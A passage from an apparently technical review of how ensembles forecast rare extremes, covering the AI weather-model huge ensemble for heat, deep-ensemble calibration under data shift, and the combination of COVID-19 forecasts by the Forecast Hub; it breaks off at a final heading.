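In a smaller pool of 58 members from the same networks, 10 (17 per cent) exceeded the threshold. So the huge ensemble made the estimate more precise without making the heat more likely. When Mahesh and colleagues resampled the members at random, the estimate ranged from 8.6 to 28 per cent for the small pool and from 17.1 to 18.9 per cent for the large one.

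The extra members matter more for rarer events. The most extreme member of a 50-member ensemble is typically about two standard deviations from the mean, while the most extreme member of the huge ensemble is typically about four. An ensemble would need about a million members to reach five.

### Why a calibrated ensemble still misses

If 50 ensemble members and the actual weather are all random draws from the same distribution, the actual value is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. It therefore exceeds every member one time in 51, or 2 per cent of the time. With 7,424 members, it does so one time in 7,425, or 0.013 per cent of the time.

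Risser and colleagues compared the huge ensemble with ECMWF's 50-member physics ensemble. For each place on land, they compared the hottest value in each member's ten-day forecasts for the summer with the hottest value in ERA5. The physics ensemble missed 5.8 per cent of the observed extremes, and the huge ensemble missed 0.6 per cent.

The physics ensemble missed about three times as many extremes as a calibrated ensemble of its size would, and the huge ensemble more than 40 times as many. Misses fell tenfold from the physics ensemble to the huge one, but would have fallen about 146-fold if both had been calibrated. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single summer in which one heatwave covers many neighbouring places. But it suggests that the remaining misses come from errors that the 29 networks share, which adding members cannot remove. In cases where the physics ensemble captured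 the heat and the huge ensemble did not, Mahesh and colleagues suspected such an error, a bias in the huge ensemble's mean.

### The fitted curve against the huge ensemble

Next, Risser and colleagues asked whether an extreme-value fit could replace the missing members. At each place, they fitted a GEV distribution to the 50 summer maxima of the physics ensemble and calculated the level that only one summer in 1,000 would exceed. They compared it with the one-in-1,000 level in the huge ensemble, which only about seven members exceeded.

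On 30.6 per cent of the land, the huge ensemble's level was hotter than the fit could readily account for, typically by 1 to 3 °C. These areas included most of Greenland, Alaska, northern and eastern Russia, eastern China and northern Africa. On 7.3 per cent of the land, the ensemble's level was exceptionally unlikely under the fit. On 41 per cent, however, the fitted level was almost certainly hotter than the ensemble's, so the fit did not understate the heat everywhere.

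This comparison mixes the effect of the fit with the effect of changing models. The researchers therefore also fitted the curve to a 58-member subset of the huge ensemble, with two members from each network. On average, the fitted level was almost 0.25 °C lower than the level counted from all 7,424 members, and the full ensemble's level was higher on 65 per cent of the land. In some places the gap reached 4 °C. The fit's 95 per cent uncertainty ranges contained the full ensemble's level on 91.7 per cent of the land, although they were 2.7 °C wide on average.

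The fit therefore had a modest cool bias, and its stated uncertainty was slightly too small. Mahesh and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the average temperature of all land, where small ensembles gave estimates of the one-in-1,000 level that were not extreme enough. Removing that bias took about 7,000 members with direct counting and about 3,000 with extreme-value methods, far more than 50 in either case.

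### Are the hotter forecasts more accurate?

The largest value in any sample grows as the sample grows, whether or not the model is good. Risser and colleagues acknowledge this and justify the huge ensemble by how rarely it misses events. But an ensemble that was far too wide would also miss few events. They answer that the networks' overall skill matches that of the physics ensemble, and that the spread of the networks' forecasts matches their typical error ten days ahead.

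These checks test the middle of the distribution more than its far end. Increasing the ensemble from 58 to 7,424 members improved the ordinary accuracy score and its threshold-weighted version by less than about 5 per cent. A third score improved by about 20 per cent, but it counts only cases where extreme heat occurred, so forecasters who exaggerate can do well on it. Mahesh and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that exaggeration would have made the other scores worse.

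A more direct test is how often the observed summer exceeded the huge ensemble's one-in-1,000 level. It did so on about 2 per cent of the land, whereas a calibrated forecast would average 0.1 per cent. By this measure the huge ensemble was too cool in the tail, though one summer is a small sample. The comparison of the two models at similar ensemble size is also consistent with a cool bias. The physics ensemble's hottest member was warmer than the hottest of the 58 network members on 65.9 per cent of the land, and almost all of that difference disappeared once the researchers subtracted each ensemble's mean.

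A global average like this cannot settle the dispute over particular regions. The networks receive no information about the land surface, such as soil moisture, while the physics model simulates it. This could matter in Greenland, where melting ice holds down the air temperature above it. Station records there show that the simulated temperatures are realistic, but not that such heat is as frequent as the huge ensemble implies.

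Risser and colleagues tested one network design in one summer, and other networks trained on the same archive might share its errors. It would take many more summers to show that the hotter forecasts are also more accurate. Mahesh and colleagues instead propose treating a large set of detailed physics simulations as the truth and testing the networks against it.

### The heaviest tail takes over

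Pooling has a further effect on extremes. Suppose one member's tail probability is S₁ and a heavier-tailed member's is S₂, with weights w₁ and w₂. Dividing the linear pool by S₂ gives

(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂)/S₂ = w₂ + w₁ × S₁/S₂

As the threshold rises, S₁ becomes negligible next to S₂, and the ratio of the pool's tail to the heavier member's approaches w₂. The pool's tail then falls at the same rate as the heavier member's. The weight changes the height of the tail but not its index, even if the weight is one in a million.

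Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, call a quantity a max-functional if its value for a mixture is always the largest of the members' values. The tail index is a max-functional when it is positive. When the indices are negative, the mixture has the tail index of the member with the highest upper bound. If the members share the same bound, the mixture has the most negative index, because the member with that index has the most probability just below the bound.

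This rule may apply to the huge ensemble, which is a mixture of 29 networks with 256 members each. About seven members determine its one-in-1,000 level, and at any one place they could all come from a single network that tends to predict higher temperatures than the others. The 58-member subset contains only two members from that network, so a curve fitted to the subset would barely reflect that network's tail. Counting how many of the hottest members come from each network would show whether this happens.

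The rule applies to averaged probabilities. Averaging the members' parameters and then calculating a probability gives a different answer. For example, two generalized Pareto tails with a scale of 1 and indices of 0 and 0.5 have an average index of 0.25.

| Threshold | Tail probability, index 0 | Tail probability, index 0.5 | Average of the two probabilities | Tail probability, average index 0.25 |
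|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.25 | 0.193 | 0.198 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.082 | 0.044 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.0083 | 0.0041 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.00038 | 0.00019 | 0.000002 |

Averaging the indices and averaging the probabilities (the linear pool) give similar results near the threshold, and averaging the indices gives the higher figure at 2. At 20, averaging the indices gives a figure lower than the linear pool's by a factor of five, and at 100 by a factor of almost 90. Quantile averaging gives about 0.0031 at 20, which is much closer to the linear pool.

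When the indices are negative, averaging parameters can give zero probability to an event that one of the models allows. In the example with a location of 31 °C and a scale of 1.8 °C, the indices −0.4 and −0.2 average to −0.3, which puts the upper bound at 37 °C. This excludes a temperature of 39.7 °C, which is possible in the model with an index of −0.2.

Averaging parameters is still sensible when the members are noisy estimates of one true index. If the true index is 0.25 and two small samples happen to give 0 and 0.5, their average is exactly right, while the linear pool's probability of exceeding a threshold of 20 is five times too high. If the two indices instead come from rival theories, one of which is true, the linear pool is the better choice, as long as its weights are sound.

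### What data can say about a tail

Brehmer and Strokorb proved that scoring past forecasts cannot settle such disagreements about the tail index. Suppose the true distribution is G, and a forecaster mixes in a small share λ of a distribution F with a heavier tail. The mixture has F's tail index however small λ is. But under any proper scoring rule, its expected score is worse than the truth's by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed number. A small enough λ therefore brings the expected score as close to the truth's as desired, while the tail index stays wrong.

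The two tails in the table show how large the error can be. Suppose the true tail has index 0, and the forecast gives it a weight of 99.9 per cent and the tail with index 0.5 a weight of 0.1 per cent. At a threshold of 20, the forecast probability is about 4,000 times too high. On the continuous ranked probability score, which is the threshold-weighted score with every value counted, the true distribution averages 0.5 and the forecast is worse by less than one ten-millionth. If the mixture is the truth and the forecast leaves out the heavy tail, the score gap is the same and the forecast probability is about 4,000 times too low.

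Asking forecasters for the tail index alone does not help, because Brehmer and Strokorb showed that no scoring function rewards an honest report of it. The expected score changes smoothly as a mixture's weight on the heavier tail rises from zero, but the index jumps as soon as that weight is above zero.

The proof concerns the limit of ever higher thresholds, and planners usually need something less extreme, such as the temperature that a place exceeds once in 100 years. Brehmer and Strokorb note that proper scores do exist for high quantiles like this one. The obstacle is then the amount of data. If an event has probability p per year and an analyst counts its occurrences in N independent years, the relative error of the estimated probability is about

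1/√(Np)

Finkel and O'Gorman (2025) calculate in *Boosting Ensembles for Statistics of Tails at Conditionally Optimal Advance Split Times* that estimating the frequency of a once-a-century storm with an error of 10 per cent takes 10,000 years of simulation. Such a period contains about 100 storms, and chance alone makes the count vary by about 10. The same precision for a once-in-1,000-years event takes 100,000 years.

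The huge ensemble contains about 28,000 simulated years, but all of them are versions of the same 92 days. It can show how much hotter that summer might have been, but not how often such summers occur. Its one-in-1,000 level is also estimated from about seven members, so by the same formula the probability has an error of about 37 per cent.

Finkel and O'Gorman studied ensemble boosting, a way to get more information about extremes from each simulated year. The analyst runs a short simulation, then restarts it shortly before each extreme with small changes, so that some of the new runs turn out worse. The analyst then corrects for having sampled extremes too often. In a simplified model of winds and storms, the method estimated the probabilities of rare extremes accurately when the restarts were well timed. If they came too late, the new runs hardly differed from the original, and if they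 came too early, the extreme disappeared.

Extreme-value fits and huge ensembles reduce sampling error, but they leave errors in the model itself, which only observations can reveal. Fifty years of good records from 60 separate regions amount to 3,000 region-years, or about 30 once-a-century heatwaves. If the regions are independent, that is enough to measure the average frequency to within about 18 per cent. For once-in-1,000-years heatwaves, the same records would contain about three events, and the error would be about 58 per cent. Even a precise average could hide forecasts that are too low for the Pacific Northwest and too high for western Europe.

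## Neural network ensembles on extreme rain and shifted data

The 29 weather networks in the huge ensemble had the same design and training data, and differed only in their random starting weights. Machine-learning researchers use such deep ensembles in many fields besides weather, mostly to estimate how far they can trust a network's answer. How well this works for rare events depends on what each member predicts and how much of their error the members share.

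### How a deep ensemble is built

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the method that most later work follows. Each network outputs a probability distribution. For a quantity such as a house price, this is a mean and a variance, and training rewards a high probability for the value that occurred. For classification, such as naming the object in a photograph, it is a probability for each class. The researchers trained five networks from different random weights, each on the whole training set in a different random order. Another common way to make members differ is to give each network its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples, but this made the results worse.

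They combined the five distributions in a linear pool with equal weights. The pool's variance is the sum of the average of the networks' own variances, which estimates the randomness in the outcome, and a term for the disagreement between the networks. An ensemble of networks that each output a single value has only the disagreement term.

For convenience, the recipe then replaces the pool of normal distributions with a single normal distribution of the same mean and variance. This can thin the tail, and in the five-model example it would do so by a factor of about 30.

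Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested a shortcut that was common at the time, which was to train several networks to predict a single value and use the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. On a benchmark for predicting a song's release year, the shortcut's 80 per cent ranges contained only 20 per cent of the true years. If the errors follow a normal curve, the spread was about a fifth of the typical error, and outcomes would exceed the shortcut's 99.9th percentile 27 per cent of the time. On Boston house prices, five single-value networks had about the same typical error as five networks that predicted full distributions (3.09 against 3.28), but a much worse logarithmic score (17.28 against 2.41, where lower is better).

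### Five networks and extreme rain

In *Multi-Quantile Regression for Extreme Precipitation Downscaling*, Najafi, Lagerwall and colleagues (2026) trained networks to turn a coarse map of the day's weather, with squares about 25 km wide, into a rainfall map with squares about 4 km wide. The training data covered about 12,400 days between 1980 and 2013. The standard network for this task outputs one value per square, and its training pulls that value towards the middle of the possible outcomes, as in the record-heat forecasts. In Florida, at least 200 mm of rain fell in 2,111 test cases, each covering one square on one day. The standard network predicted that much in only 88 of them.

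The researchers' alternative has four outputs: the median and the 95th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles of the day's rain. Its training uses the pinball loss, which for a percentile level τ, a prediction q and observed rain y is

loss = τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise

For a prediction of the 99.9th percentile, being one millimetre too low adds 999 times as much to the loss as being one millimetre too high. The average loss is therefore smallest when the rain exceeds the prediction one time in 1,000.

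For comparison, Najafi and colleagues built an ensemble of five single-value networks and took percentiles from their five predictions. They also ran one single-value network 30 times with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). All three methods used the same basic design and training data.

| Method and region | Typical error (mm) | Rain above 95th percentile (target 5%) | Above 99th (target 1%) | Above 99.9th (target 0.1%) |
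|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks, Florida | 8.62 | 25.6% | 25.1% | 25.0% |
| 30 dropout runs, Florida | 16.73 | 26.7% | 25.7% | 25.5% |
| Four-percentile network, Florida | 8.67 | 4.9% | 1.8% | 0.43% |
| Five networks, California | 2.73 | 13.6% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 30 dropout runs, California | 2.99 | 15.0% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Four-percentile network, California | 2.88 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.16% |

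The five-network ensemble had the smallest typical error in both regions, yet rain exceeded its 99.9th percentile 250 times as often as it should have in Florida and 133 times as often in California. Dry cases lower the overall exceedance rate because zero rain cannot exceed a forecast of zero or more. About 66 per cent of the Florida cases were dry, so the exceedances must have come from the wet third, where rain passed the supposed one-in-1,000 level roughly three times out of four.

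Part of this failure comes from having only five members, which is too few to give a meaningful 99.9th percentile. The usual interpolation puts the 95th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles all just below the highest prediction. Even if the five predictions were random draws from the true distribution, the outcome could exceed all of them one time in six.

The dropout runs suggest that a larger ensemble would not have been enough. If the 30 runs were fair draws from the distribution of possible rainfall, actual rainfall would exceed all of them at most one time in 31, or about 3 per cent. It did so about 25 per cent of the time in Florida and 14 per cent in California. Each run estimated the same middle value, so the extra runs landed near the others. The runs left out the first term of the variance formula, the randomness of the rain itself.

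Najafi and colleagues conclude that methods based on samples of this kind cannot capture heavy tails, but their evidence supports this only for ensembles of networks that each output a single value. They note that in the original method each network outputs a distribution, but they did not test that version. It might also fail to capture the tail if those distributions are normal, because heavy rain has a fatter tail. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had suggested heavier-tailed outputs for such cases.

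The four-percentile network also understates the tail, though by much less. In Florida, rain exceeded the network's 99.9th percentile about four times too often overall and 15 times too often on wet days. Across five repeats from different random starts, rain exceeded it 0.47 per cent of the time on average, against a target of 0.1 per cent, so the error did not come from one unlucky run.

### Why averaging class probabilities lowers confidence

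In classification, members do output probabilities, and pooling them has a different effect. A classifier's confidence is the probability of its most likely class. Researchers usually test it with the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

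Suppose one network gives a photograph a 90 per cent probability of showing a cat and 10 per cent of showing a dog, and another gives 20 and 80. Their average confidence is 85 per cent, but the pool's is only 55, because it gives 55 per cent to the cat and 45 to the dog. Whenever members prefer different classes, the pool is less confident than they are on average.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, worked out the effect for a yes-or-no event. For a forecast p and an outcome y, coded 1 or 0, they define

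D = average of [(y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

D is zero for a calibrated forecast, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For an equally weighted pool,

D(pool) = mean of the members' D − 2 × average variance of the members' probabilities

If two networks give 90 and 70 per cent, the variance is 0.01 and the pool's D falls by 0.02. A pool of calibrated members is therefore underconfident whenever any two of them differ. This is another form of Gneiting and Ranjan's result about linear pools. If the members are overconfident, as neural networks often are, the same reduction improves the pool.

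In the experiments, ensembles of 30 networks were consistently less confident than their members. This harmed calibration most clearly with mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and tends to leave networks underconfident. On a benchmark with 100 image classes, dropout models trained with mixup had a calibration error of 4.9 per cent individually and 9.1 per cent as an ensemble.

Pooling also makes predictions more accurate without making them more certain. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained ensembles of 100 networks to forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, in a simulated climate. The pool was right more often than any of its members, but its probabilities could not become correspondingly more confident. For forecasts up to about three months ahead, its probability scores were worse than those of its best member.

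Underconfidence of this kind usually errs on the safe side by giving rare classes too much probability, but the usual correction, temperature scaling, can make their probabilities too low. It raises every class probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, with a single T fitted on held-out data. Rahaman and Thiery advise pooling first and fitting T afterwards, which halved the calibration error in some of their tests with little training data. An underconfident pool needs a T below 1, and a T of 0.8 lowers the probability of a yes-or-no event from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,600. The fit depends almost entirely on common cases, so it doesn't check whether the lower probability is right for the rare event.

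### When the data shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of these methods under distribution shift. They trained networks on two standard sets of photographs and tested them on copies corrupted in 16 ways, such as blur, at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the corruption grew. Ensembles of ten networks performed best at the stronger intensities, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images worked well on clean images but much less well on corrupted ones. When networks trained on handwritten digits were given images that were not digits, most methods gave wrong answers with high confidence.

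The best-calibrated method in a comparison can still be unreliable on shifted data. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a deep ensemble classified 95.2 per cent of clean images correctly, with a calibration error of 0.007. On the most corrupted images, its accuracy was 57.5 per cent and its calibration error was 0.206, still the lowest of the methods compared. If all of that error was overconfidence, the ensemble's average confidence on those images was about 78 per cent.

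Rahaman and Thiery's formula shows how one ensemble can be underconfident on familiar data and overconfident on unfamiliar data. On familiar data, the members' D is often near zero, so subtracting the variance makes the pool's D negative. Far from the training data, the members become overconfident, and subtracting the variance cancels this only if they also disagree a great deal. In Rahaman and Thiery's tests, overconfidence grew with an image's distance from the training set.

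The formula may also explain a disagreement about whether to calibrate models before or after pooling them. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner. Ensembling improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data. Under shift, calibrating each member before pooling worked better than calibrating the pool, the reverse of Rahaman and Thiery's advice. Pooling calibrated members leaves the ensemble underconfident on familiar data, which can offset the overconfidence that shift causes. Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data.

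Their study included foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to a task. These models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, and ensembles of them gave the best results overall. But the benefit of ensembling can disappear under a severe shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports tests of foundation models on satellite images with simulated cloud cover. For one model, ensembling lowered the calibration error by 0.009 at the first level of cloud and by 0.026 at the third, but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth.

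None of these tests measures the probability of a rare and dangerous class. The expected calibration error uses only the probability of the top class, so it would hardly change if a network gave a dangerous class 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000. The Brier score is similarly insensitive because it is quadratic. Ovadia and colleagues warn that the logarithmic score can put too much weight on tail probabilities.

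### How much disagreement adds

The case for using ensembles on shifted data assumes that members agree on familiar data and disagree elsewhere. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into the members' average uncertainty and their disagreement. Disagreement was higher on shifted images. But among images with the same average uncertainty, it was nearly the same for familiar and shifted data, so it added almost no information about shift beyond what the average uncertainty already showed.

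They also found that a single larger network could match an ensemble. An ensemble of four standard networks had nearly the same Brier score as one wider network, and both improved on the same images. Across many designs, an ensemble's performance on familiar data predicted its performance on shifted data, just as for single networks. An ensemble still beat its average member, so the choice is between several small networks and one large one.

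McAfee and Barnes found a case where disagreement among ensemble members did add useful information. They trained three ensembles on simulated years up to 1949, 2024 and 2098, then tested all three on the simulated climate through 2098. As the Pacific warmed, errors and disagreement among members both grew, most of all in the two ensembles not trained on the warmer climate. The uncertainty each member predicted fell for forecasts more than about ten months ahead, so a user with a single network would have seen slightly less uncertainty attached to worse forecasts.

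The two findings may differ because El Niño forecasts more than a few months ahead are very uncertain even in a familiar climate, whereas most photographs have a clear answer. Disagreement among the models was a useful sign that the data had shifted but a poor measure of how much the forecasts worsened. It rose most at the shortest lead times, while errors grew more, in relative terms, at five to ten months. It also rose by similar amounts whatever the state of the Pacific, although forecasts starting from La Niña, the cool phase, deteriorated most.

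Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cautioned that a fuller Bayesian average, taken over every possible setting of the network, need not be robust when the data shift, even if it is computed exactly. It is also very hard to compute. Near-exact computations by Izmailov and colleagues in 2021, cited by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, showed that approximations that need less computation often differ substantially from the true average. Gillis and Trappenberg still rate deep ensembles as the gold standard among practical methods.

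### Linear pool or quantile average

When the members output distributions for a quantity, forecasters can also average the quantiles of those distributions. Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, compared this with the linear pool for three types of network. In a simulation with normally distributed errors, quantile averaging closed up to 12.5 per cent of the gap between the average network's score and a perfect forecast's, against 2.5 per cent for the linear pool. It also scored better on forecasts of wind gusts over Germany, where the linear pool improved on the average network by at most 1.6 per cent. Most of the gain came from the first ten members.

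Such members differ only through randomness in their training, so they are noisy estimates of one distribution, and that noise widens the linear pool's forecast. Schulz and Lerch suggest that the linear pool may still suit members with different designs or data. In a second simulation, the outcomes were skewed, so networks restricted to normal distributions had the wrong shape. The linear pool beat quantile averaging there, but neither method produced calibrated forecasts.

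These comparisons used a score for the whole distribution and ranges of about 90 per cent, so they give little evidence about extremes, where the choice matters most.

### Errors that all members share

Suppose each member's mean squared error consists of a part S that is common to all members and an individual part D that is independent from one member to the next. For the average of n members,

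mean squared error = S + D/n

Adding members reduces only the individual part of the error, and the ensemble's spread measures only that part. It can be small, as it was for the rainfall networks. A single-value network had a typical error of 8.97 mm in Florida, and the average of five had 8.62 mm. With independent errors, averaging would have cut it to about 4 mm. If that single network was typical of the five, about 90 per cent of its squared error was common to all of them, and the individual part corresponds to a spread of about 2.8 mm, a third of the typical error. The common part includes rain that no network could have predicted from the coarse map, but a user who treats the spread as the total uncertainty misses that too.

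The members of some ensembles share even more. To save computing, BatchEnsemble members use mostly the same weights, and in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* the ensemble behaved more like one network than like several. The satellite-image ensembles in *Beyond Accuracy* consist of small classifiers, called probes, that all read the output of the same large pretrained model, so any information that model loses under thick cloud is lost to every probe.

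Fully separate networks can also agree on a wrong answer. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then tested it on letters. The members agreed most on the letter I, because it looks like a 1. Their agreement came from the digits they had all been trained on, and adding members would only have strengthened it.

McAfee and Barnes note that disagreement between networks cannot detect shifts that do not show in the inputs. If the same ocean conditions began to lead to different El Niño outcomes, the networks' predictions would not change, and neither would their disagreement.

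The simplest reason for networks to share an error about a rare event is that the event never occurred in their training data. Suppose a failure happens once in 5,000 cases and five networks all learn from the same 10,000 cases. The chance that those cases include no failure, so that none of the five networks is trained on one, is about 13.5 per cent. If each network had its own 10,000 cases, the chance that all five lacked an example would be about 1 in 22,000. Dividing the original 10,000 cases among the five networks would not help, because if the full set has no failures, neither does any part of it.

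## COVID-19 forecasts combined from many teams

Networks trained on the same data share many of their errors. Epidemic ensembles can have more varied members, because separate teams choose their own methods, data and assumptions. In April 2020, a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub to collect such forecasts. Universities, companies, government agencies and a few individuals submitted predictions of deaths and, from July 2020, of reported cases. Each week the Hub combined them into an ensemble forecast, which the CDC published.

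About half of the early teams used compartmental models (Taylor and Taylor, 2020, *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*). These models estimate how fast people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. Other teams simulated individual people, fitted statistical trends or trained neural networks.

### How the Hub combined the forecasts

For each place and week, teams submitted quantiles instead of a full distribution. They gave 23 for deaths, from the 1st to the 99th percentile, and 7 for cases, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th. The lowest and highest case quantiles form a 95 per cent prediction interval. The format does not show how a team spread the 2.5 per cent of probability above its top case quantile, so nobody can tell from these forecasts how large a one-in-1,000 surge in cases would be.

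The Hub combined the teams' quantiles one level at a time. According to *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022), the weekly death ensemble used the mean of the teams' values at each level from its first week, ending 6 June 2020, to the week ending 18 July, and the median from the week ending 25 July. Taylor and Taylor, writing on 16 August, still described a simple average, but they studied cumulative deaths and may have relied on an older description. The dates in Cramer and colleagues are safer to rely on because the Hub's organisers helped write that paper. The case ensemble used the median throughout the period that researchers later evaluated.

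Outliers have little effect on the median. Taylor and Taylor noticed several outlying forecasts for New York and Florida, and in their comparison on the Hub's death data the mean did well for the places with the most deaths, while the median and some related methods did better elsewhere. The median is weak when the outliers are right. Reported cases exceed the ensemble's 97.5th percentile only if they exceed the 97.5th percentiles of at least half the teams, however high the other teams' forecasts reach.

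### Missed surges

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases that 24 teams made between July 2020 and December 2021, one to four weeks ahead. It compared them with a baseline that repeats the latest week's number and estimates its uncertainty from past changes. Only seven models beat this baseline for the states, and 11 for the country as a whole. The Hub's ensemble beat it at every geographic scale, and only LNQ-ens1 did better than the ensemble overall.

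When the winter wave began in November 2020, the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals for the states contained fewer than half of the reported case counts, even one week ahead. Coverage fell below 50 per cent again as the Delta and Omicron waves grew. In the last set of forecasts that the CDC posted, in December 2021, reported cases fell outside the interval in most places at every lead time. The CDC then stopped publishing case forecasts.

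Scoring forecasts only in growth phases picked out afterwards makes any forecaster look worse, and Cramer and colleagues warn about such tests. But the intervals were also too narrow over the whole period. No model's 50 per cent intervals contained more than 36 per cent of the reported numbers at any scale. Some models' 95 per cent intervals contained as few as 23 per cent, and only those of LNQ-ens1 contained at least 90 per cent at all scales. LNQ-ens1 combined three machine-learning models with weights its team chose by hand each week. The team stopped submitting in June 2021, so its good record doesn't cover Delta or Omicron.

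### Narrow forecasts and discarded disagreement

The teams' intervals were too narrow, and taking the median also discarded the disagreement between teams. To separate the two effects, suppose a state reported 10,000 cases last week. Six of nine teams expect 10,000 again and three expect 15,000, and each team's forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000.

| Combination | 97.5th percentile | Chance of more than 14,000 cases | Chance of more than 20,000 cases |
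|---|---|---|---|
| Median of quantiles | 11,960 | 1 in 32,000 | practically 0 |
| Mean of quantiles | 13,630 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| Linear pool | 16,440 | 28 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |

If 15,000 cases follow, only the linear pool's interval contains that number, because the pool includes the high forecasts from the three alarmed teams. Every method's interval would miss 20,000 cases, because no team gave that number a real chance.

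The Hub's ensemble must have missed surges partly because the teams' own forecasts were too narrow, since any count above the median ensemble's interval is also above the intervals of at least half the teams. Lopez and colleagues found that the ensemble and other models often predicted a possible or probable rise, but a slower one than occurred. The baseline outscored most teams in rising and falling phases only because its intervals were wider. Reported cases are among the first signs of a wave, so the teams had little earlier data from which to predict one. Only three of the 26 models assumed that people would change their behaviour during the forecast period.

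The median forecast still did better than most of the teams it combined. For deaths, Cramer and colleagues found that the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals contained 90 per cent of the reported numbers. The median coverage among the 26 team models they evaluated was about 78 per cent, and only two did better than the ensemble. When some teams forecast too high and others too low, the combined forecast is better centred, so its intervals can contain more outcomes without being unusually wide. Deaths are also easier to predict because they follow reported cases.

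### Alternative futures or noise

A linear pool would have widened the combined forecast, but whether that improves it depends on why the teams disagree. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, recommend the linear pool when the models represent alternative futures, because it keeps their disagreement, and quantile averaging when each model is a noisy estimate of the same distribution, because it cancels the noise. The rule is meant for cases where nobody can check the methods against data, such as when a projection assumes a policy that no government adopts. They warn that, when misapplied, quantile averaging may understate extreme events and a linear pool overstates them.

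A simulated outbreak among 1,000 people illustrates the rule. Four models assume different transmission rates. Two of them also assume that immunity lasts, and two that it fades after about six months on average. If immunity lasts, at most 1,000 infections can occur in the year. If it fades, the disease may die out after the first wave or persist and cause 1,500 to 2,000 infections. The linear pool keeps both possibilities, while quantile averaging puts a peak in the gap between them, at 1,000 to 1,500 infections. The linear pool scored better on 84 per cent of the simulated outcomes.

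The result was different for the largest number of cases in any week. That peak comes before immunity fades, so the models differ mainly in their transmission rates. Quantile averaging scored better on 54 per cent of outcomes, and on 71 per cent when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates. The simulated truth always lay within the range of the models, so these results do not cover a surge that no model predicts.

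Both kinds of disagreement arose in a 2020 exercise. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked 16 groups with 17 models how four policies on reopening workplaces would affect a typical US county of 100,000 people over six months. In the first round, the groups gave different numbers of closed days even for the policy of keeping workplaces closed throughout, because they had counted from different dates. After a discussion, they all gave the same number. They still disagreed about infections and deaths because much about the virus was unknown, and the researchers preserved that disagreement by combining the results in a linear pool.

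The range covering the middle 50 per cent of outcomes tended to be less than half as wide in a single model's forecast as in the pooled forecast. This difference matters for hospital planning. The pooled forecast gave a county with 200 beds a 34 per cent chance of running out if workplaces reopened two weeks after the peak, and an 11 per cent chance if they stayed closed. The median forecasts of peak demand were similar for the two policies, so a planner who saw only the medians would have missed most of the difference in risk.

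Shea and colleagues compared the pool with 84 real counties of similar size that kept stay-at-home orders. The middle half of these counties had between 27 and 71 deaths, with a median of 48. The pool's middle half ran from 12 to 228, with a median of 73. The pool did not understate deaths, but its range was about five times as wide as the counties'. The researchers had expected a wider range, because the counties show only some of the paths the outbreak could have taken.

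### The Scenario Modeling Hub and trimming

That exercise helped lay the groundwork for the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began sending projections to the CDC in December 2020. Its teams project how an epidemic would develop over several months under different assumptions, such as low vaccine uptake or a new variant. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* that a trimmed linear pool worked best for these longer projections because the models were more overconfident there. They note that a plain linear pool tends to be too wide for short-term forecasts.

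Trimming leaves out some of the models' probabilities at each threshold and averages the rest. Exterior trimming drops the highest and lowest, which narrows the combined forecast. The median is its most extreme form. Interior trimming drops the middle ones, which widens the combined forecast and suits cases where the models are overconfident and agree closely. When Howerton and colleagues added a fifth model with an unusually high transmission rate to their simulation, exterior trimming improved the linear pool's forecast of the peak in 69 per cent of outcomes.

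The effect on a rare event can be much larger. In the earlier five-model example, exterior trimming drops the one wide model and lowers the linear pool's probability of an outcome above 5 from 1.2 in 1,000 to 3 in 10 million. Interior trimming drops the middle three models and raises the probability from 1.2 to 3.1 in 1,000. Exterior trimming therefore makes sense if the outlying model contains a mistake, but it is dangerous if that model is the only one that includes a real threat. Howerton and colleagues suggest the choice should depend on which case is more likely.

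### Would a linear pool have caught the surges?

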